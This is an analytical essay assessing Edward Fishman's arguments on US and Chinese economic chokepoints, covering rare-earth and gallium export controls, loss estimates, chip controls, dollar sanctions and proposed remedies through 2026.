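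China kept using mineral controls during the truce. In January 2026 it tightened restrictions on dual-use exports to Japan, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. When Trump visited Beijing in May, American companies were still struggling to get Chinese gallium, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Teer found that exports of key materials had not returned to their original levels by September.

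The suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. On November 9 China extended the pause on the October rules by two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi then met at a summit in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). On November 24 China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales by two months, but kept its ban on sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

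A Chinese researcher quoted by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the second extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also means that Washington must negotiate under a new deadline in January, which fits Fishman and Gewirtz's description of an open-ended negotiation in which China appears stronger. But Beijing's veto is not complete, since China granted both extensions even though Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres in the same month.

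### The $600 billion estimate

In his most striking evidence for the strength of the rare-earth weapon, Fishman compares the $3.4 billion China earns from rare-earth exports with the more than $600 billion the US would lose from a 30 percent cut in neodymium supply. That ratio of almost 180 to one might be an underestimate, since the $3.4 billion covers sales to the whole world and China could hurt the US without giving up all of them.

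The problem is the loss estimate. Fishman cites a US Geological Survey figure for neodymium of 2.2 percent of GDP, which probably comes from the model in *A model to assess industry vulnerability to disruptions in mineral commodity supplies* (Manley, Alonso and Nassar, 2022). The model assumes a disruption and estimates which industries would suffer, but does not estimate how likely the disruption is. CSIS cites a 2022 analysis by Survey experts with a very similar result for gallium, in which a 30 percent disruption would cut American output by $602 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP.

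The Survey later published a much smaller estimate for gallium. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* estimates that a complete halt to Chinese exports of both metals would reduce US GDP by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9 billion. Gallium alone accounts for $3.1 billion, about a two-hundredth of the loss in the earlier analysis, even though a complete halt by the main supplier sounds like the more serious disruption.

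The metal is the same, so most of the difference must come from how the models work. *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) describes the Survey's newer approach in full. The model first removes a country's supplies for a year. Prices then rise, which reduces demand and leads producers elsewhere to use their spare capacity. Finally, the model estimates how the remaining shortage spreads through 402 American industries, assuming that businesses stay as close as they can to their normal activity.

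It also counts only the part of each industry that uses the mineral. Many semiconductors contain no gallium, so an estimate that treated the whole semiconductor industry as at risk from a gallium shortage would be far too high. The International Energy Agency's figure of more than $1.5 trillion in potential direct American losses from rare-earth controls is so large partly because it includes the value of downstream products that depend on rare earths.

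In the 2025 version of the Survey's model, the largest expected loss for any of 84 minerals was just under $4.5 billion. An expected loss is the damage from a cut-off multiplied by its probability. The Survey set that probability at 100 percent for 17 minerals that China had already restricted, including dysprosium and terbium, two of the rare earths used in magnets, so their small expected losses reflect limited predicted damage, not a low probability.

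Neodymium is not one of the 17, so the model cannot directly replace Fishman's number. His example also has a problem, because China had not restricted neodymium itself. The controls affect neodymium magnets because manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, which are restricted, to help the magnets withstand heat. An automaker can therefore run out of magnets even if neodymium is available.

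The newer model could be too optimistic. It covers one mineral at a time, although China restricted seven rare earths together, and it assumes that the US could buy supplies diverted from other countries. In 2025, Ford had to stop making an expensive product because a cheap part was missing. The model lets companies adjust over a year, so it may miss much of the damage that such shortages do in the first few weeks.

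Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, tried to account for the links between industries and companies' ability to switch materials. They estimate that losing 80 percent of rare-earth supplies would cost the US 1.5 percent of GDP, or more than $400 billion, if companies found it hard to switch, as they would in the first year. But this disruption is much larger than the one in Fishman's example, and the losses become negligible over longer periods.

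Analysts at the bank Macquarie put the cost to the US far lower, at just over $1 billion in a year for Chinese controls on samarium, lutetium, terbium and dysprosium, according to *China’s critical minerals curb has billion-dollar impact on US GDP*. They say the strategic harm would matter more. The US bought about $120 million of rare earths from China in 2024, not counting magnets, so even by this estimate the US would lose about eight times what China would give up in sales.

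Fishman is therefore probably right that cutting off rare earths hurts the buyer much more than the seller, at least for the first year. His ratio of 180 to one isn't reliable, and it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of a long embargo. The shortages of 2025 ended too soon to show what those effects would be.

### How long China can keep the advantage

China's power over rare earths should shrink as other countries find substitutes, just as Fishman expects American power over chips to shrink. Beijing may have sped this up by cutting off Europe and other countries that had not started the trade fight. In February 2026, ministers from more than 50 countries attended an American meeting on critical minerals. Fishman describes the meeting as an attempt to break China's monopoly.

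The US government is spending heavily on new mineral supply. The Defense Department has become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the country, and the government has signed an $8.5 billion rare-earths pact with Australia, according to Fortune (2026). The Defense Department also has $100 billion of loan authority for critical minerals, and the administration is building a $12 billion stockpile.

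Rerouting could weaken the Chinese controls sooner. A ban on direct sales has little effect if a company in a third country can buy Chinese minerals and resell them to an American factory. The Geological Survey assumes in its model that China can prevent such resale, so its estimates would be too high if enforcement were weak. The October 2025 rules would have given Beijing more power over resale, which may be one reason it has suspended them rather than withdrawing them.

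Estimates of how long replacement will take differ a great deal:

- **Two years:** Bessent's estimate for breaking China's leverage over the rare-earth supply chain.
- **Three to five years:** Fishman and Gewirtz's best case for breaking the chokepoint, made in November 2025. That would mean 2028 to 2030.
- **Nine years:** the typical time for a rare-earth mining project to reach production, according to Fishman.
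- **A decade or more:** the time needed to build American processing capacity, according to EconoFact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?*

Fishman's figures of three to five years and nine years are compatible. The US could break China's near-monopoly by finding enough supply elsewhere to keep its most important factories running, long before it could replace everything it buys from China. Existing mines can also expand faster than new ones can open. Bessent's two years, however, would require almost everything to go well.

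The evidence from late 2026 doesn't favour Bessent. A Pentagon rule due to take effect on January 1, 2027 will bar magnets with any Chinese content from defence supply chains. The rule is already a year late, and defence contractors are asking for more delays because no Western source can meet their needs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Carmakers will probably find it harder to leave Chinese suppliers than defence companies, which use relatively few magnets and have a customer willing to pay more for them.

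China can also make the alternatives unprofitable. Beijing has enough control over rare earths to either withhold them or sell them so cheaply that new competitors fail. Private investors already consider new mines and refineries unattractive, so these projects will need government support for years, even when Chinese supplies are plentiful and the problem no longer seems urgent.

New rare-earth supplies would not remove China's other chokepoints. When Beijing sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, the company had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Fishman also says China has strong leverage in pharmaceuticals, and Teer adds older types of semiconductor.

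## How long US leverage lasts: Fishman's case in 2025 and 2026 and the replies to it

Fishman expects American and Chinese chokepoints to weaken for the same reason. He ends *Chokepoints* with his "impossible trinity", the idea that any two of economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition can exist together, but not all three.

During the Cold War, the Western and Soviet blocs were intense rivals but traded very little, so neither had much to fear from being cut off. In the 1990s trade spread to Russia and China, and the rivalry seemed to be over. Western companies relied on just-in-time deliveries of Chinese parts, and Europeans on Russian gas, because, as Fishman told Folkman, they saw no reason for a friend to cut them off. The rivalry has since returned while trade continues, so governments no longer feel secure.

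Fishman doubts that governments can live with this insecurity for long, and he sees little chance of the rivalry ending within a decade. He therefore expects countries to become less interdependent. A chokepoint gives power only over countries that depend on it, so both Washington and Beijing lose leverage as those countries find other suppliers or make things themselves. Fishman doesn't welcome this, and said on *Lawfare Daily* that states without economic weapons would turn back to military force and that states unable to secure resources through trade would be tempted to seize them. He gave Trump's interest in Greenland's minerals as an early sign.

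Fishman wrote this part of the book last. He usually explains history through the decisions of individuals, but he changed his approach here because the trend was so regular. Each president since George W. Bush had imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before.

The trinity is a pattern drawn from three periods, and all its elements are matters of degree. A country can, for example, trade a little less with a rival and feel a little safer. So the argument implies that American and Chinese chokepoints will fade, but not when or which will fade first.

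### Posen's case for China

Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thinks China had the stronger position from the start of the 2025 trade war. In *Trade Wars Are Easy to Lose*, a *Foreign Affairs* article from that April, he argued that China has escalation dominance, the ability to answer any move by an opponent with a more damaging one.

Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that China was "playing with a pair of twos", because the US sold China only a fifth as much as it bought. Posen argued that this imbalance favors China, because when trade stops, the seller loses money and the buyer loses goods. China can make up for the lost money by selling elsewhere, cutting spending or drawing on its large savings. The US would have to do without pharmaceutical ingredients, cheap chips and critical minerals, and the shortages would fall on particular industries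 and households. Posen warned that a near-total halt to Chinese imports would bring stagflation, in which the economy shrinks while prices rise. He called it "wildly reckless" to cut off trade before lining up other suppliers.

Fishman takes this as advice to pursue détente until the US is less dependent on China. He says the idea has become conventional wisdom in Washington, where some Trump officials quote the former Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's maxim "hide your strength, bide your time". Fishman objects that this approach would give Beijing a veto over American policy during the most important decade of the rivalry.

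Fishman's version of Posen's claim is broader than the original. Posen wrote that China had escalation dominance "in this trade war", which was mainly a contest of tariffs, while Fishman responds as if the claim covered every economic weapon. The two men hardly disagree on tariffs, since Fishman also thinks the American import market is too small to be a chokepoint. Chinese exporters quickly found other customers in 2025, which supports Posen. Posen's reasoning helps Fishman on chips, where China is the buyer. If Washington blocks a sale, an American company loses revenue and China loses a product it cannot yet make.

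Other analysts reach different conclusions. According to an analysis published by WITA, a Washington trade association, China has escalation dominance on tariffs because it could stand the pain longer. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy whom Econlib quotes, thinks neither side has it, because both have already gone far beyond trade measures. He adds that both believe they have it, which seems more dangerous than if one of them actually did.

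Washington has in effect been trying détente since the Busan truce. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the administration did not respond to Chinese cyberespionage with new sanctions or export controls because it feared upsetting the truce. In *Trump’s strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake* (2026), Ratner, a former Pentagon official responsible for the region, sees the appeal of pausing until the US is stronger but thinks it is a mistake to expect China to show restraint in return.

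The first year gives him some support. Beijing kept its older mineral licences and tightened controls on Japan, but left its most sweeping rules suspended. A pause helps only if the US uses it to build other supplies, and a year is too short to judge whether it is doing so.

### ZTE and the problem of speed

Fishman replies to Posen that the strongest American chokepoints are "far harder to overcome than China's". He names the dollar, advanced semiconductor technology and jet engines. Refining rare earths takes a lot of capital and causes great environmental damage, but other countries know how to do it. He thinks American AI models could become another chokepoint if the US keeps its lead. But in the same essay he quotes the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu, who write that China is level or ahead in several technologies, "notably at the A.I. frontier".

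Fishman wants Washington to prepare threats serious enough to stop Beijing from using its minerals as leverage. His model is the 2018 ban that nearly destroyed ZTE.

ZTE is a weak precedent for this. China had not yet built the licensing system it now uses to restrict minerals, and it responded to the ban by appealing to Trump rather than retaliating. A better guide to what would happen today is the autumn of 2025, when Beijing used its rare-earth rules to get Washington to withdraw a new export control. The US also made no threat to Beijing in the ZTE case. It punished a company for lying to it, then lifted the ban. The case shows that American controls can do great harm quickly, but not that threatening such harm would change Chinese policy.

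Cutting off a product that is hard to replace does not always hurt quickly. The time China would need to copy a jet engine matters over a decade, but a confrontation like the one in 2025 can end within weeks, and the side whose factories stop first is at a disadvantage. ZTE stopped quickly because it needed a steady supply of chips to put into its products. An AI chip already in a data centre keeps working after sales end. Fishman's best figure for the chip chokepoint, Nvidia's share of the AI market, therefore describes a dependence that would hurt China slowly, while his best example of speed, ZTE, involves a different kind of chip. A ban on jet engines would probably also delay production of new Chinese airliners well before it grounded existing ones.

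Dollar sanctions can work much faster. In 2018, the Trump administration sanctioned Oleg Deripaska, the Russian owner of the aluminium company Rusal. Rusal was close to collapse within days, according to Fishman. But aluminium prices soared, and Trump backed out without getting anything in return.

China would be a much larger target. Fishman and Gewirtz say it still settles about two-thirds of its foreign trade in dollars. They also point out that Washington has never imposed full blocking sanctions, which cut a target off from the dollar system, on a major Chinese company. It has not done so even to Hikvision, a surveillance firm that officials have long considered sanctioning. If the US has an answer to rare earths that works within weeks, it is probably blocking sanctions on major Chinese companies. Nobody knows how much these would hurt American importers and banks, so it's hard to say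 whether the dollar would pass Fishman's own test of doing far less harm to the side that uses it than to the target.

### Which lasts longer

Fishman's case is stronger over a period of years. In *The Burn and the Choke*, an assessment for the defence website War on the Rocks, Camba (2026) concludes that if both countries had pushed their 2025 export controls to the limit, US leverage from chip controls would have lasted longer than China's leverage from rare-earth controls.

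Much of his argument is about how buyers respond to a shock. After China's 2010 dispute with Japan, rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found new suppliers and paid for permanent capacity abroad. Europe replaced most of its Russian energy imports within two years of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Mines and refineries that could not compete with cheap Chinese supplies become attractive once Beijing cuts those supplies off. Stockpiles also give some buyers time to wait. Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's stock of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars.

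Camba also argues that a rare-earth ban would hurt Chinese manufacturers, because traders would hoard material and push up prices at home. The Chinese price of one important rare-earth oxide rose by about 40 percent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments. This argument is less convincing, because a ban on exports should leave more material in China and Beijing can punish hoarders.

Fishman's case for chips depends partly on China continuing to buy them. He argues that sales of slightly older processors keep Chinese companies tied to American hardware and help pay for the next American generation. He made this argument in January 2026, just after Trump approved the H200. Beijing then kept most of those chips out of the mainland, so this cycle has largely stopped for now. Citing the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Camba estimates that smuggled chips made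 up only 6 to 10 percent of China's AI computing capacity in 2024. By 2026 Chinese companies were getting far more computing power by renting it abroad.

Camba admits that supplies of dysprosium and terbium, the restricted rare earths used in magnets, will expand more slowly than those of other minerals, because they are hard to separate and almost all the processing is in China. Many of the new projects he lists would not reach full capacity until the early 2030s. Even on his account, the US could be exposed for about another five years, long enough for several more confrontations.

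Wessner (2026) is more doubtful about the American side. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, he thinks export controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting US lead, and he wants to combine narrower restrictions with steady investment in American innovation. Fishman agrees about the investment. He told Folkman that a country in a technology race has to run faster as well as hold its opponent back, and that China has had more practice at the industrial policy this requires.

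### Tolerance for pain

Fishman thinks the US has the means to win an economic confrontation but lacks the will. He calls its low tolerance for pain the "Achilles' heel" of American economic warfare, and says the rest of the world has noticed. He argues that American presidents turned to sanctions after Iraq and Afghanistan because voters were tired of war. But an economic war with a major power raises prices for nearly everyone, so it can be as politically risky as a limited military one.

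Trump dropped his highest tariffs when markets fell. In March 2026, after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices rose, his administration eased sanctions on Russian oil. It also lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil while the US was at war with Iran. Fishman also criticises Biden, who avoided aggressive sanctions on Russian oil in 2022 although polls suggested that most Americans would accept higher fuel prices to punish Moscow. He wants presidents to tell voters that economic warfare will cost them money and explain why it is worth it. He also wants the US to use less oil, so that petrol prices have less influence on its foreign policy.

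Biden's caution may have been better politics than Fishman allows. Fishman told Anderson that inflation was probably a large part of why Kamala Harris lost in 2024, though he doubted that sanctions on Russia had decided the election.

Fishman's diagnosis also brings him closer to Posen than he seems to think. If economic warfare depends on which side can bear more pain, as he says, and China has shown that it can bear more, then China has something like escalation dominance for now. They still disagree about how quickly the US could change this. Fishman treats tolerance for pain mainly as a matter of leadership, while Posen attributes it largely to the structure of trade, because a country can spread a loss of income across its economy more easily than a shortage of parts. Rare earths fit Posen's account better. A president might persuade drivers to pay more for petrol, but a carmaker can't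 build cars without magnets, however patient the public is.

Fishman's emphasis has shifted since his book came out. In March 2025, his example of American exposure to retaliation was imports of Russian nuclear fuel. By November, after two rounds of rare-earth controls, Fishman and Gewirtz wrote that Beijing had "gained the upper hand". In January 2026, he told Folkman that the US had stopped waging economic war on China for the time being. In an essay that spring, he wrote that Washington had "ample leverage" to face down any country.

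These statements are compatible, since the November article also listed strong American weapons that Trump had not used. But the later essay puts more weight on American willpower and less on the years it will take to replace Chinese minerals. In November 2026, on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*, Fishman and McGuire discussed a more basic problem, the loopholes China uses to get around the chip controls. A new American rule had closed only some of them.

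### The dollar, China's standby system and the allies

Fishman considers the dollar the most powerful American chokepoint, and he thinks China is preparing for the day it loses access. Chinese leaders saw what sanctions did to Russia in 2014 and launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) the following year. CIPS clears renminbi payments without Western intermediaries, and about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries take part. China has also created a digital currency and helped to develop mBridge, a platform on which central banks can pay one another directly.

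None of these is close to replacing the dollar. Foreigners are wary of holding renminbi because China restricts the movement of money out of the country and its courts offer them little protection. Fishman describes the system as "a kind of insurance policy" that China could expand quickly in a crisis. If the US cut China off during a conflict over Taiwan, the 120 or so countries whose largest trading partner is China would have to decide how to keep paying it, and many might use a Chinese system that already worked.

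Russia has tried this on a small scale. After 2014 it moved the processing of domestic card payments inside the country, so Russians could still use their cards at home when Visa and Mastercard pulled out in 2022. That was much easier than settling China's foreign trade. The number of institutions in CIPS is also a poor measure of how much they could handle in an emergency, because a bank can join without sending many payments through it. China may also want more than insurance, since in early 2026 the Communist Party's main journal published a speech in which Xi called for the renminbi to become a reserve currency.

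Fishman suspects that the euro is a greater threat. It is easy to exchange, stable governments back it, and it already makes up about 20 percent of central bank reserves, compared with 57 percent for the dollar. If only the dollar carries the risk of sanctions, governments that fear them have a good alternative. He therefore wants the US to impose sanctions jointly with the other countries that issue major currencies, so that moving to the euro, pound or yen would be no safer.

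He compares two cases as evidence. After the US acted alone against Rusal in 2018, Russia's central bank moved its dollar holdings mainly into euros, with some renminbi and gold. In 2022, the G7 countries together froze the Russian central bank's reserves. Over the next three years, the dollar's share of international payments rose, while the shares of the euro, the pound and the yen fell.

The explanation is plausible, but the first case measures the reserves of a government that had good reason to expect more sanctions, while the second measures payments worldwide. Oil prices and US interest rates also rose in 2022, which would have increased the use of dollars anyway. Because the G7 froze reserves, a better test would be whether other governments that feared the same treatment moved theirs. The evidence does suggest that joint sanctions did not cause the quick damage to the dollar that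 some American officials had feared.

Allies have also begun protecting themselves, sometimes against measures that Washington has never used on them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have more than 70 percent of the world market for cloud computing. European governments are paying for their own systems, replacing American software in sensitive agencies and building "sovereign clouds" out of American reach. In the spring of 2026, Fishman listed cloud services among the areas the US had not yet exploited. The November rule on renting advanced chips in foreign data centres comes close to exploiting them, although its targets are Chinese companies.

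### The remedies

Fishman's first rule is to leave false chokepoints alone. This would have ruled out the 2025 tariffs on China, and adopting it has no downside. But officials can misjudge what counts as a chokepoint. By Fishman's account, before the war with Iran they assumed that Iran would need to lay many mines to close the Strait of Hormuz and would block its own oil by doing so. Iran closed it with a few drone and missile strikes, and its own tankers kept sailing. Using a true chokepoint also encourages other countries to escape it, so the rule would slow the loss of American leverage but not stop it.

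He also wants Congress to limit the president's power to impose sanctions. The law already protects food, medicine and informational materials. He would add more sectors that the president could not sanction without congressional approval, and restrict sanctions on treaty allies. He thinks recent sanctions on targets including a Brazilian supreme court judge, Colombia's president and judges of the International Criminal Court damaged confidence in the US. In March 2025 he had suggested that the administration drop a dozen or more sanctions programmes that did little good. A year later he called legislation the only workable solution, because warnings from officials of both parties since 2016 about Washington's reliance on economic leverage had not led to restraint.

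Congress may not be much more restrained. Trump sanctioned Deripaska in 2018 after Congress passed a law pressing him to act against Russian oligarchs, so Fishman's main example of harmful unilateral sanctions began with legislators. A president would also have little reason to sign a law that took away so much power.

Fishman proposes that the US and its allies develop a parallel supply of minerals, much as China is doing with payments. They would build enough mines and refineries to break China's monopoly, and expand them in an emergency. This would be far cheaper than replacing everything China sells, but China could still undercut the new plants on price. Teer argues that supply-side measures alone will fail, and that allied governments must also protect demand for minerals from outside China. Fishman supports a similar idea, a proposed American trade zone whose members would set minimum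 prices and buy minerals from one another.

He would like to turn this into a broader economic security alliance covering medicines, batteries and other goods in which China has chokepoints. He cites research by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on what they call a "fragmentation doom loop". When one country leaves a shared market to protect itself, the market becomes less valuable to the others, so more of them leave. American "Buy American" rules may have started something like this, and in February 2026 European leaders proposed their own "Buy European" measures.

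The alliance needs partners who trust Washington, and Trump threatened several of them with tariffs in January 2026 over Greenland. Fishman has worried about this since the book came out. He told Folkman that Trump was leading the US towards a world where every nation fends for itself and Americans would not feel comfortable relying even on Canada for medicines.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist whose earlier work Fishman cites, objects more generally to the race for leverage. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026), he argues that everyone becomes less secure when all try to use chokepoints. He points to ASML's EUV machines, in which lasers hit droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second and mirrors from the German company Zeiss collect the light.

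Washington needed the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China, and it would need the same help from Europe and Japan to keep the chip controls working as China improves. This weakens Fishman's claim that the US usually needs allies to protect the dollar's standing rather than to make its sanctions hurt, though the claim may be true of banks. Fishman expects the chip chokepoint to outlast China's chokepoint in minerals, but it is also the one that the US would find hardest to hold alone.
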